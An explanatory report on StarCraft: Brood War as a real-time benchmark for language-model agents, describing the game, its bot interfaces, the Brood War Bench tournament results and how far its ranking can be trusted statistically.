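# StarCraft: Brood War as a real-time test of language-model agents

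## What is Brood War, and how does a language model play it?

StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy video game that Blizzard Entertainment released in December 1998 as an expansion of StarCraft. Players gather resources, build and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. South Korea has a professional scene with sponsors and televised tournaments, and researchers have used the game to test AI since 2009. Its newest players are coding agents, which are language models (AI that produces text) that can run commands on a computer. In Ben Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, from September 2026, such agents played 171 games against one another, and none got beyond beginner level.

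### A match from start to finish

In a standard match, two players start in different parts of a map, each with one main building and four workers. The workers dig minerals from nearby deposits, and can collect gas from a geyser once the player has put an extraction building on it. Everything costs minerals, and the better units also cost gas. Throughout the match, the player chooses between more workers, which bring more income later, more fighters, which can win or save the game now, and technology, which unlocks stronger fighters. Jay's *StarCraft bots* gives a famous example, the "zerg rush", in which the player gives up early income to produce cheap fighters quickly and hopes to catch the opponent unprepared. The rush works better on a small map because the opponent has done less by the time the attack arrives.

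Fog of war hides most of what the opponent does, because players see only what their own units and buildings can currently see. They have to send scouts to find out more, and that information is soon out of date. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed, though humans usually concede well before that. If nobody concedes, the winner has to find and destroy every building, and some buildings can fly to another corner of the map.

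Each player picks one of three races:

- Terrans are humans with versatile units. Their basic soldier is the Marine, a rifleman who comes out of a building named the Barracks. The flying buildings are theirs.
- The Protoss have expensive units that take long to make and are hard to kill. Their worker is the Probe. Their basic fighter, the Zealot, has to stand next to its target to hurt it. The photon cannon is a Protoss building that shoots at enemies within range. It is mainly a defence, but in a "photon rush" a player sends a Probe across the map to put cannons up beside the opponent's base.
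- The Zerg are insect-like, cheap and weak one by one, and they win by numbers. Their Mutalisk is a flying attacker that takes some patience to reach: the player must first upgrade the main building to a Lair and then build a Spire.

The races play very differently, but *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) singles out how well balanced they are.

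### Macro, micro, and how fast a player has to be

Players divide their work into macro and micro. Macro is running the economy and production, which means keeping workers busy, spending money as it comes in, and expanding to new deposits at the right time. Micro is steering individual units in a fight, such as pulling back a wounded one before it dies. Ontañón and colleagues write that good macro usually gives a player the larger army, while good micro keeps units alive longer.

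The two jobs run on different timescales. The survey roughly estimates that a player changes strategy about every three minutes, tactics every thirty seconds, and an individual unit's actions about once a second. The player has to handle all three at once, and they compete for attention. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, warns that players who focus too much on micro may fall behind in the economy.

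Actions per minute (APM) is the usual measure of how fast someone plays. Actions include selecting a unit, sending it somewhere, training a soldier and starting a piece of research. Guinness World Records' *Most actions per minute in a videogame* puts a new player at perhaps 20 APM after a week and a professional at a sustained rate of around 180, with bursts above 1,000 in battle. Other figures are higher, with Korean professionals commonly averaging 250 to 350 and beginners typically staying below 50.

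Part of the disagreement is about how to count actions. *Actions per Minute*, an article in the player-written encyclopedia Liquipedia, explains that no standard method exists. One popular replay tool counts selecting a unit but ignores clicks on the minimap, and it leaves out the first 150 seconds of the game. "Effective APM" is meant to exclude redundant actions, such as sending the same unit to the same spot five times or ordering a building the player cannot afford. But the article notes that some repetition is sensible on a bad connection, and that what counts as redundant is a matter of opinion.

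The ten best-placed entrants in Brood War Bench averaged between 8 and 26 actions per minute, which is a beginner's rate for a human. The comparison is rough because a human has to click on a unit before giving it an order, while a program can address the unit directly. Weber also notes that bots can send orders to many units at the same time. A program may therefore get more done per action than a beginner with the same number of actions per minute.

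Brood War advances in frames. A frame is the smallest step of the game's clock, in which the program updates every unit and building. StarCraft AI's *Frame Rate*, a page for bot programmers, distinguishes these updates from how often the computer redraws the screen. The speed setting determines the time between frames, which is 167 milliseconds at "Slowest" and 42 at "Fastest", the speed of competitive play. "Fastest" gives 23.81 frames a second, usually rounded to 24, so a 25-minute game has about 36,000 frames. At every setting, the game keeps running while a player decides what to do.

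### How a program gets into the game

Blizzard did not supply a way for outside programs to play Brood War, so fans made one, the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), which appeared in 2009. BWAPI is a free, open-source C++ programming framework. It connects to the running game, sends a program information about the state of play, and passes the program's orders back to the game. Its developers acknowledge that it is a third-party "hack" that breaks the game's licence terms.

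By default, BWAPI gives a program only the information its player could see. When an enemy unit moves back into the fog, BWAPI stops providing its data, so the program must have saved anything it will need later. BWAPI also blocks the mouse and keyboard so that no human can help. Users can turn these defaults off, but the game then displays a notice at the start of the match. Without these restrictions, results would be hard to interpret, because a program that saw the whole map would never need to scout or guess.

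BWAPI drives the original game and runs only on Windows. A bot author known as tscmoo found the original game awkward for machine learning and for running automated games in bulk, and rewrote the engine from scratch as OpenBW. Its developers introduced it on the community site TeamLiquid in December 2016 and published the code in June 2017. OpenBW has to match the original engine exactly, because a replay file stores the players' inputs and the engine recomputes everything that follows from them. A small deviation in how one unit moves soon grows into a different game. The companion OpenBWAPI offers the same interface as BWAPI and lets bot authors develop and run their programs on Linux. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) still used BWAPI and OpenBW, for a contest between bots that language models had written.

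In this report, a bot is a program that plays without calling a language model. Bots have competed in yearly tournaments since 2010, when the AIIDE conference held the first, and two more series began in 2011 (Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*). Bots were weak by human standards for a long time, but in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the sequel, StarCraft II, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It was limited to 22 actions per five seconds (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019).

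AlphaStar was a neural network that, unlike a chatbot, could only play StarCraft II. Its makers trained it first to imitate human replays, then for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself and other opponents. Language models came to the series later. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a text version of StarCraft II to test them in.

### What a language model does differently

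A bot's programmer makes most of its decisions before the match begins, by writing a function called onFrame(). StarCraft AI's *BWAPI and BWMirror (Java)* explains that the game calls this function on every frame, 23.81 times a second at full speed. The function might contain a rule such as "if there are 50 minerals and the main building is idle, train a worker". A computer can check this almost instantly, so the bot can act quickly even when its decision is bad.

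A language model reads text and writes it one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token takes a little time, so longer answers arrive later. Software called the harness connects the model to the game. It gives the model a text description of the game, including the minerals in the bank, the buildings, the units and their positions, and details such as an enemy Probe near the mineral line. The model usually writes out some reasoning, then gives a command, such as to train two Zealots and send the idle workers back to mining. The reasoning tokens have no effect on the game. The harness runs the command and returns a new description, and the cycle repeats. The harness also controls how much of the earlier game stays in the text that the model reads.

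A bot receives an updated game state every 42 milliseconds, but a language-model agent receives one only once per pass through its loop, and the match continues however long each pass takes.

How long a model takes depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting. The usual levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher effort generally means more reasoning tokens and more time. Swerdlow entered some models several times at different settings, so OpenAI's Codex Astra, for example, appears in the results as three separate competitors, at low, medium and xhigh. Developers choose their own labels, which do not line up across companies. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, set out to run every model at its maximum, which was "max" for most of them but "high" for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

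The harness varies as well. McPheeters ran all models in one common harness in September 2026, then in October ran each in its own developer's harness. A common harness makes the comparison cleaner, while a developer's own harness is closer to what its customers use. Either way, a score reflects the model, its harness and its effort setting together, and it can be hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

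Some harnesses also let an agent start subagents, which are further model sessions that each take on part of the work. This seems to suit a real-time game, because the sessions can run at the same time and the work already divides into separate jobs. Codex often split its game this way, with one subagent for the economy, one for producing the army and one for commanding it. But each session works only from its own text, so the one commanding the army can't take a planned build-up into account unless another session passes the plan on.

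### Why testers like the game

Brood War has too many possible moves for a program to plan by brute force. A chess player picks from about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts around 80 moves. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a Brood War player with 50 to 200 units, each with some ten possible orders, faces between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ combinations on every frame. Nearly all of those combinations are pointless, so finding a decent one is easier than the number suggests. But there are still too many for a program to search ahead through them, as chess programs normally do, unless the programmer simplifies the game first. Rewards are also slow to arrive. *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) notes that in the sequel, where a game can last an hour, an early decision may not pay off for a long time.

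They also stressed that a player sees only part of the map and has to make up for it with memory and planning. Scouting helps a player learn what the opponent has already built, but it helps less with predicting what the opponent will do next, which takes some model of how the opponent thinks. Poker also has hidden information, but the game pauses until the player acts, while a Brood War player has to guess and keep giving workers orders at the same time. Jay likens the task to controlling a robot, without the trouble with cameras and motors. Vinyals and colleagues name self-driving cars and personal assistants among the real-world uses that also combine quick decisions with incomplete information.

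Experiments with AlphaStar give some idea of how much speed matters. In a simplified version of the set-up, researchers trained agents with different limits on actions per minute. Tighter limits made the agents significantly worse. To the researchers' surprise, looser limits also made them worse, possibly because those agents spent their training getting better at small fights instead of learning a range of strategies.

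## How does Brood War Bench work, and what happened in its games?

Brood War Bench started as a game for friends. Ben Swerdlow is the chief executive and co-founder of Freestyle, which builds Linux virtual machines for AI agents, according to Mastra's *Freestyle's CEO Runs His Cloud From a House*. As an experiment, he built a version of Brood War in which players could tell their agents what to do, but only the agents could give orders in the game.

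The friends Swerdlow played it with had played only a couple of games of StarCraft before, but they did surprisingly well. When he asked why, they said they hadn't done much beyond asking the agent to attack, and it had built a small army and carried out the whole attack. The benchmark was his way of finding out how far the agents would get on their own.

Playing alone is harder than the friends' games might suggest. A person who types "attack" has already decided that it is time to stop building up. Without a human, the agent has to decide for itself when to attack, expand, scout or defend.

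### The set-up

OpenAI's models played through Codex and Anthropic's through Claude Code, the companies' own coding agents. The other models were Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The agents sent their orders in batches, so their actions were unevenly spaced. An agent averaging ten actions a minute may do nothing for half a minute and then give five orders at once. Swerdlow's logs record the numbers of batches and reasoning tokens, and his site has a replay viewer where anyone can watch the games.

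Swerdlow describes three of Claude Fable's games, and its buildings show that it played Zerg in one, Protoss in another and Terran in the third. The longest game he describes lasted 43 minutes, so any time limit was at least that long.

Swerdlow's results and his notes on the games leave out the maps, the game speed, the prompts and how races were assigned. They also don't cover what an agent received when it checked on the game, or how often it could check.

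The missing game speed matters a lot, because half a minute of thought uses up only a quarter as many frames at "Slowest" as at "Fastest". The missing prompt could matter too, since an agent told that the game won't wait may play differently from one that has to find out. Swerdlow also doesn't name the interface between the agents and the game. If it works like BWAPI with its default settings, the agents could see only what their own units saw. If it showed them the whole map, sending soldiers into a well-defended base was a much worse mistake.

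McPheeters is far more specific about StarSkirmish Bench, which came out in the same month. Every game is Protoss against Protoss on one of three named maps, and if a game reaches 60 minutes, the side with the higher score for kills and destroyed buildings wins. Freestyle's busy company blog has no post on how Brood War Bench works, but it does have a July 2026 essay by Swerdlow on designing software interfaces for agents, in which he argues that what suits a human may not suit an agent. He doesn't describe the interface he built for this game, which is more of a pity given that argument.

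### Who played

The format was probably a round robin, in which every system plays every other system once. Each of the top ten systems played 18 games. If the others did too, the 171 games, with two systems in each, involved 19 systems (342 / 18), and a round robin of 19 systems gives each one 18 games.

Swerdlow's charts list nine models:

- OpenAI has four of them: Astra, 5.6 Sol, 5.6 Luna and 5.6 Terra. Astra and Sol each appear at low, medium and xhigh effort. If Luna and Terra did the same, Codex accounts for twelve systems.
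- Anthropic has four: Claude Fable, Opus 5, Sonnet and Haiku. Fable and Opus 5 have no effort label on the leaderboard. If all four entered once, that brings the total to sixteen.
- Grok 4.6 would then fill the last three places. Swerdlow mentions it at medium and xhigh, so the third was presumably low.

Only four of the nineteen are guesses: Luna at medium and xhigh, Terra at low, and Grok at low.

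"Codex Astra" is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing it in phases on 3 September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). 9to5Mac reports that at first only members of Daybreak, an OpenAI cybersecurity programme, could use it. Swerdlow published in the same month, so his strongest player had been released at most a few weeks earlier.

Sol, Luna and Terra are labelled GPT-5.6, the release before Astra. This Sol is older than the GPT-6 Sol that McPheeters tested at the end of September, and the name Terra is unrelated to the Terran race. Swerdlow gives no version for Fable, Sonnet or Haiku, although Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about language models, was already citing separate scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the day Astra came out.

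Entering the same model at several effort levels takes very little work, because the effort setting is a single line in Codex's configuration file (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI*). Swerdlow's leaderboard doesn't list the version of Codex used, whereas Snorkel AI's code-quality leaderboard, which includes some of the same models, lists the harness version for each one. The version could matter because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces, alongside the new model, a Codex update meant to speed up its computer use. If the Sol games ran on an older Codex, a little of Astra's lead may come from the newer software.

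### The leaderboard

These are the ten best systems. "Cost" is the average cost per game in US dollars.

| Rank | System | Wins | Losses | APM | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Codex Astra, xhigh | 18 | 0 | 12.6 | 10.54 |
| 2 | Codex Astra, medium | 16 | 2 | 17.2 | 15.11 |
| 3 | Claude Fable | 15 | 3 | 12.6 | 12.24 |
| 4 | Codex Astra, low | 14 | 4 | 25.7 | 21.07 |
| 5 | Codex 5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 5 | 10.1 | 5.12 |
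| 6 | Codex 5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 6 | 18.1 | 9.23 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 6 | 10.5 | 20.78 |
| 8 | Codex 5.6 Sol, xhigh | 11 | 7 | 8.0 | 3.23 |
| 9 | Codex 5.6 Luna, low | 9 | 9 | 23.8 | 0.42 |
| 10 | Codex 5.6 Terra, xhigh | 9 | 9 | 15.8 | 2.10 |

By elimination, ranks 11 to 19 belong to Luna at medium and xhigh, Terra at low and medium, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and the three Groks. These nine systems won only 6 of their 90 games against the top ten. The top ten lost 51 games in total, and 45 of those losses came from the 45 games they played against each other.

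Swerdlow calls Astra the clear leader, and the game results support him. Its three entrants lost six games, three of them to one another. Against all other models, Astra won 45 of 48 games. Fable came closest, with three losses. One must have been to Astra at xhigh, which beat every opponent, and another was to Opus 5.

The models' order in Brood War differs from what general tests would predict. Willison quotes results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index puts Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. In Brood War, Astra did much better than Sol and slightly better than Fable. Speed might be part of the reason. OpenAI estimates that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Slow responses are a disadvantage in Brood War because the game continues while a model works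 out its next commands, whereas some tests pause until the model answers. But operating a desktop differs from sending batches of game commands, so this explanation is only a guess.

Models that gave more orders did not reliably win more games. Astra at xhigh and Fable both averaged 12.6 actions a minute. Luna at low effort gave almost twice as many orders and won half its games.

Luna at low effort cost 42 cents a game, while Opus 5 cost nearly fifty times as much and won three more games. The top ten systems cost about $1,800 in total. At the same effort level, a game with Astra cost between 2.3 and 3.3 times as much as a game with Sol. Vaughan puts Astra's price per token at 2.5 times Sol's, so price probably accounts for much of the gap. For both models, the lower effort settings acted more often and cost more per game than the higher ones.

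### Five minutes in

Swerdlow also charts how the players developed over the course of a game. The figures for the five-minute mark, which appear to be averages over each model's games, already set Grok apart from the other two:

| At 5:00 | Codex Astra | Claude Fable | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 14.7 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| Army and support units | 8.3 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Finished buildings | 6.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
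| Finished research and upgrades | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unspent minerals | 241 | 249 | 537 |
| Unspent gas | 151 | 327 | 245 |

A player normally starts with four workers, so Grok had added only three or four in five minutes. It had about half as many workers as Astra and should have been earning much less, yet it had more than twice as many minerals left over. A worker costs 50 minerals, so Grok had enough to buy ten more immediately but was giving too few orders to spend them.

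Astra and Fable look much more alike. Fable had two more workers, one more building and a slightly smaller army. It also had more than twice as much unspent gas. Players usually collect gas early to get better technology, but at five minutes Fable had finished very little research and had not used most of its gas. Both models also had around 250 unspent minerals, enough for five more workers.

The results were also similar. Astra's three entrants together won 89% of their games, and Fable won 83%. Any difference between them was barely visible in how much each had built by the fifth minute.

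### How Codex played

In StarCraft, "cheese" is an early trick attack that works mainly because the opponent isn't ready for it. Swerdlow sums up the results by saying that Codex found cheese before macro, which is building up an economy and producing an army.

When Codex played Protoss, it often sent a Probe across the map to attack the opponent's workers or buildings, and in game G043 it sent six. A Probe is a weak fighter, and a human would normally send a worker or two to chase it off and keep playing. The opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime. Workers that were already mining kept mining, but the agents weren't training new ones, putting up buildings or spending the minerals, so a single Probe could hold up their entire development.

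It isn't clear how much credit Codex deserves for this. Harassing enemy workers is an old trick among human players, and Codex may have learned it from writing about the game. Nothing in Swerdlow's account suggests that Codex was deliberately exploiting its opponents' slow thinking. The trick would also do much less damage to an opponent that responded quickly.

Codex was much worse at the slower work of building an army and keeping it supplied. It delayed technology, sent basic soldiers into defended bases one or two at a time, and used its workers to fight as a last resort when it was losing. Game G005 shows both sides of its play within a couple of minutes, when a Probe arrives in the enemy base and Zealots then trickle in after it.

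Attacking with a trickle of units is much weaker than attacking with all of them at once. Suppose one player has five Zealots and the other has five equally good defenders. If the Zealots arrive together, it's an even fight. If they arrive one by one, each faces five enemies alone and dies before doing much harm, so most or all of the defenders survive, even though the attacker has spent the same money. Swerdlow points out that human beginners make this mistake all the time because they haven't learned to wait until they have enough units.

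Part of Codex's problem was that its subagents for the economy, production and the army hardly communicated. The production subagent would be working towards a large army, but the army subagent sent each new soldier to attack immediately because it had no information that more were coming.

Both subagents acted reasonably given what they knew. A commander with one soldier and no word of reinforcements has little reason to hold that soldier back. The system lacked a message such as "wait until there are ten" and an agent responsible for sending it.

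When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it was much better at planning when to attack and getting its subagents to work together. So the subagents could coordinate when told to, but mostly didn't on their own. This also helps explain the friends' good results. They contributed very little, but deciding when to attack was among the things Codex handled worst.

Swerdlow doesn't compare Codex's play with and without subagents, or count the games in which it split the work among them. A single session would at least have worked from one plan, but it would have had to handle the economy, production and fighting one after another while the game ran on. Using subagents can't have been ruinous against these opponents, since Codex systems took eight of the top ten places. But most of those opponents were also Codex systems, and may well have had the same trouble.

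Codex could also be persistent when losing. In G009, Terra at medium effort, playing as the Terrans, had lost its army and its main base. A player is only beaten when every building is gone, so Terra lifted off its last Command Center, the Terran main building, and flew it towards the opposite corner of the map, about 25 minutes into the game according to the replay link. It survived for another six minutes before losing. The escape was a sensible use of the rules, and it shows that the agent was still following events and giving orders long after the position was lost.

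### How Fable and Grok played

Swerdlow admits to rooting for Claude Fable in quite a few games. Most of the other models stopped at the first type of soldier they could make, while Fable usually tried to build an economy and advance through the technology tree, the chain of buildings in which each unlocks the next.

In G007 it played Zerg, paid for both the Lair and the Spire, and had Mutalisks by around the eleventh minute. It won.

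In G027 Fable played Protoss and developed more advanced technology. It built a Robotics Facility, which makes machines, and an Observatory, which unlocks an invisible flying scout. It also built a Citadel of Adun and then the Templar Archives, which requires the Citadel and unlocks some of the most powerful Protoss soldiers. Fable won this game too. Swerdlow lists the buildings but not the units Fable made with them, so it's hard to tell whether the technology won the game or whether Fable was already far enough ahead to spend resources on it.

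G036 shows the risk in playing this way. Fable, playing Terran, had built a Factory, which produces vehicles, and an Academy, which unlocks medics and Marine upgrades, when Opus 5 overran it roughly nine or ten minutes in. Swerdlow's caption for the replay is "The build does not become an army". A Factory can't fight, so the player has to survive until the technology strengthens the army. Strong human players scout to find out how much technology they can safely build. Fable seems to have been better at building things in the right order than at timing them safely.

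Grok 4.6 made only two Zealots in G002, at medium effort, and three Marines in G003, at xhigh. None of them reached the enemy base. The model wrote long stretches of reasoning but sent very few batches of commands. In the most extreme case, G043, it produced no combat units in 43 minutes. Swerdlow writes that the games looked less like bad strategies than like failures to keep observing and acting. The unspent minerals at five minutes fit that description better than they fit one of his headline conclusions, that the Grok models "are not smart enough to play Brood War yet", because an agent that checks the game regularly has many chances to build more units.

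### Beginners, all of them

Swerdlow thinks the winners played at beginner level too. He says even Astra and Fable could not build a complex army, defend against a simple attack or carry out a definite strategy. He thinks a human beginner using a photon rush would have won all of these games.

That is easy to believe, because the defender can stop the rush only by killing the Probe or the unfinished cannons before the cannons start shooting. These agents could lose dozens of seconds to a lone Probe that wasn't building anything.

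Swerdlow's verdict is still a prediction, because all 171 games were between agents and neither a human beginner nor an ordinary bot tried the rush. He bases it on watching the games, and gives no rating that would place the agents on a human scale. Astra's perfect record shows only that it was the best of these nineteen agents. The agents' mistakes do support his verdict. They attacked with a few units at a time, left money unspent and built technology with nothing to protect it, all of which players learn to stop doing early on.

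Semafor reports that OpenAI introduced its new model, Astra, as meaningfully approximating "artificial general intelligence". Within a few weeks, Astra was unbeaten at Brood War, but Swerdlow thought it still couldn't fend off a simple attack. Even so, watching the agents play left him more excited than he had been in a while, and he expects them to get a lot better.

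## How far can the ranking be trusted?

Codex Astra at xhigh won all 18 of its games. It might lose one or two in a second tournament, because language models vary from run to run and small early differences can decide a match. A win rate over 18 games is a fairly rough estimate of how often a system would win in the long run.

### What 18 games can support

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true win rate about 95% of the time. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed win rate over n games. This formula fails for Astra at xhigh, which won all 18 of its games. Its p̂ is 1, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 18 games leave no uncertainty about its true win rate.

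*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated results and found that textbook intervals miss the true rate too often in small samples. It recommends Bayesian or Wilson intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for win-or-lose data. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true win rate p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p̂ is the observed win rate and n is the number of games. For 18 wins in 18 games, the interval runs from 18 / (18 + 3.84), or about 82%, to 100%.

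| Wins out of 18 | Place | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 1 | 82–100% |
| 16 | 2 | 67–97% |
| 15 | 3 | 61–94% |
| 14 | 4 | 55–91% |
| 13 | 5 | 49–88% |
| 12 | 6 and 7 | 44–84% |
| 11 | 8 | 39–80% |
| 9 | 9 and 10 | 29–71% |

The order of most of the middle places could easily have been different. Fifth place is only four wins ahead of tenth, and two equally good systems would finish at least that far apart in nearly one tournament in four. Even the gap between first and third could be due to chance. Astra at xhigh and Claude Fable lost three games between them, and if they were equally strong, one of them would have all three losses about a quarter of the time.

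Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though. The intervals for second and ninth place overlap slightly at around 70%, but luck alone would produce a gap of seven wins only two or three times in a hundred.

The intervals also treat all 18 games as equally hard, which they weren't. The top ten almost always beat the bottom nine, so the order within the top ten depends mainly on the nine games each system played against the others there. Even winning all nine would put the lower limit of a system's interval at only 70%.

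### One game per pair

Swerdlow writes that Astra beat all other models "consistently", but Fable is a partial exception. Fable lost to Astra at xhigh effort, to Opus 5, and in only one other game. In a single round robin it also played Astra at medium and at low effort, so it must have won at least one of those two games. Either Astra or Fable therefore won 2–1 across their three games.

A single game also has only one map and one pair of races, so the result can't show whether the winner played better or had a favorable map or matchup. *Steamhammer*, a bot, can play all three races, and its developer rates the current versions strongest as Zerg, then Protoss, then Terran. In the previous series, Protoss came first. Race could matter for the agents too, since Swerdlow reports that Codex sent a Probe to harass the enemy specifically in its Protoss games.

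Each system apparently played every other system once, so the schedule balanced the opponents. Race and map could have evened out over a system's 18 games, but not within the single game between any two systems.

Tournaments for ordinary bots deal with this by playing far more games. In 2015 the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition ran day and night for two weeks, with a full round robin on each of ten maps. In the September round of StarSkirmish Bench, McPheeters had every pair of bots play six times, twice on each of three maps, with Protoss on both sides. In October each bot played 18 games against each opponent, as many as a Brood War Bench system played in total.

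McPheeters also had each model write five bots from scratch. The best and worst bots from Gemini 4 Argon were 18 percentage points apart in win rate, and those from GPT-6 Astra were 9 points apart. Writing a bot differs from playing live, so an agent's play may vary more or less than this. But it probably varies somewhat, and Swerdlow tried each pairing only once.

### Harnesses and servers

Swerdlow's charts offer a comparison by harness, but no model played in more than one, so this is really a comparison of companies.

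Astra's lead over Sol is easier to interpret than its lead over Fable, because Astra and Sol both ran in Codex at the same three effort levels. Astra won 48 of its 54 games, and Sol won 36. Fable ran in Claude Code, so it differs from Astra in both model and harness. If Codex handles long-running commands better than Claude Code, part of Astra's lead over Fable may come from the harness rather than the model.

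The ranking in StarSkirmish Bench changed between its two rounds, perhaps partly because the set-up changed. In September, using the common harness, McPheeters found GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first. In October, using the companies' own harnesses, Astra was clearly first and Opus 5.5 was practically tied with two others for third. The effort setting, the scoring and the opponents also changed, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the harness.

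Server load can also distort the ranking, because a model answers more slowly when its provider's computers are busy, which gives its opponent extra time to build and attack. A guide that Freestyle, Swerdlow's company, published in the same month recommends measuring the delay before a model's first token, the time per token, the speed under many simultaneous requests and the slowest responses. The leaderboard includes none of these figures. Astra was also in the middle of a phased release, so its servers could have been unusually quiet or busy.

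### A field full of near-copies

Twelve of the nineteen systems were probably OpenAI models in Codex. If so, each Claude system played two-thirds of its games against them, and an agent that happened to play well against Codex's typical behavior could win up to twelve games that way. The three Astra entrants also had a slightly easier schedule, because each faced Astra twice while all other systems faced it three times.

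*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always picks rock will get a high rating if the organisers admit more players who always pick scissors. The paper found a similar distortion among teams of simulated footballers. Elo, the rating system used in chess, ranked team B first and team A fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time, but A won or drew 59.7% of their games.

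*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a remedy called Nash averaging. It is based on a game in which two people each secretly choose a system from the list and score by how often their choice beats the other's. If one system always did best, they would both choose it, but usually they have to mix their choices so that the other person can't exploit them. The best mixture gives each system a weight, and a system's rating is its average result against that mixture. Adding an exact copy of a system changes no ratings, because the copy shares the original's weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection to games with more players and to games where one side's gain isn't the other's loss.

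These methods only guarantee protection against true copies, which *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes as agents that mimic another and leave the order of all the others unchanged. Sol at low effort and Sol at xhigh are related but not copies. Nash averaging would also be useless on Swerdlow's results. Astra at xhigh beat every other system, so both players in the game that Nash averaging sets up would always choose it, and the other eighteen systems would all get the same rating for losing their one game to it. The method needs several games per pair to produce informative ratings.

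### No outside opponent

In any round robin without draws, the average win rate is 50%, however well or badly everyone plays. Luna at low effort won half its games, so it was average for this field. An average player in a field of professionals, or of people who had never seen the game, could have the same record.

A fixed opponent would solve this. The MicroRTS LLM Competition, a 2026 contest in a simpler strategy game, scores language models against six reference programs on two map sizes. It also publishes games between the models, but these don't count towards the score. McPheeters's October round likewise used a fixed roster of bots.

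Brood War Bench compares the agents with human players only through Swerdlow's untested prediction that a beginner's photon rush "would win every single one of these games". The rush might well win most games, but winning all of them is much harder. A beginner has to build a Forge before any cannons, then put up a Pylon near the enemy to power them, and can easily do this too slowly or in the wrong place. Some agents also attacked early, and a beginner busy placing cannons across the map might not defend well at home.

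Supporting the claim of "every single one" would take many games. By the Wilson formula, even 73 straight wins would show only that the rush works at least 95% of the time. For a more modest test, a programmer could write a bot that always tries the same photon rush and run it ten times against each of the top ten systems. At the systems' average cost of about $10 a game, this would cost only around $1,000, and probably less because rushes tend to end games early.

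It would also test one skill at a time, which most strategy-game benchmarks don't do well. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for lacking controlled tests of different strategic demands. An agent that loses a full game of Brood War may have failed at defence, production or something else, and the win-loss record doesn't show which.

### Who ran it, and who has checked it

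Swerdlow built the benchmark, chose the games to discuss and wrote the conclusions. The results are labeled "Powered By Freestyle", so his own company, Freestyle, is also the sponsor. Freestyle publishes a guide to running AI evaluations on its virtual machines, so it has an obvious interest in the benchmark getting attention. But it has no obvious interest in which model wins, and the conclusion that "none of them can play" does little to promote agents.

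Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the benchmark, so there are no replies from Swerdlow either. Nobody seems to have rerun it with later models, although McPheeters was already testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by mid-October.

### What holds up anyway

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to luck. The ten highest-ranked systems won 84 of their 90 games against the other nine. Sorting systems by their results exaggerates any gap, because the lucky ones end up at the top, but if all nineteen had been equally good, the top ten would have won only about two-thirds of those games.

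Much of what Swerdlow reports doesn't depend on the ranking. Grok at xhigh failed to produce a combat unit in 43 minutes, which would be just as striking wherever it had finished. Anyone can watch the replays to check whether Codex sent its soldiers in one at a time.

It is harder to judge how typical these games were, because Swerdlow names eight of the 171 and gives no count when he writes that something happened "often" or "frequently". Someone else could use the replays to find out, for instance, how many Probe attacks stopped the opponent from building, and for how long.

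### A better tournament

A tournament could produce better data without many more games. Nine models at one effort level each would make 36 pairs, and six games per pair would total 216, only 45 more than Swerdlow ran. Each model would play 48 games. A model that won two-thirds of them would have an interval of about 53% to 78%, compared with 44% to 84% now. Six games would also let each pair play twice on each of three maps, as in StarSkirmish Bench, with one race throughout. However, the tournament could no longer compare effort settings.

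Each model should also play a few fixed bots, ideally including one that does the photon rush and one that builds up slowly. Games against human beginners would also help, since the agents are supposed to play at that level. At least some models should play in both a common harness and their own company's, to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

The most useful addition would be to play the same matches with the game paused while an agent thinks. The software could hold the next frame until the agent sends its orders, then run the game for a fixed time, perhaps two seconds, before pausing again. Server speed and the length of the model's reasoning would then no longer affect the results.

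An agent could play the same bot on the same maps with and without the pauses. If it won half its games in real time and 80% with pauses, slow thinking would explain many of its losses. If it still sent in Zealots one at a time and lost just as often, thinking faster wouldn't have helped. About 40 games in each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 80%.

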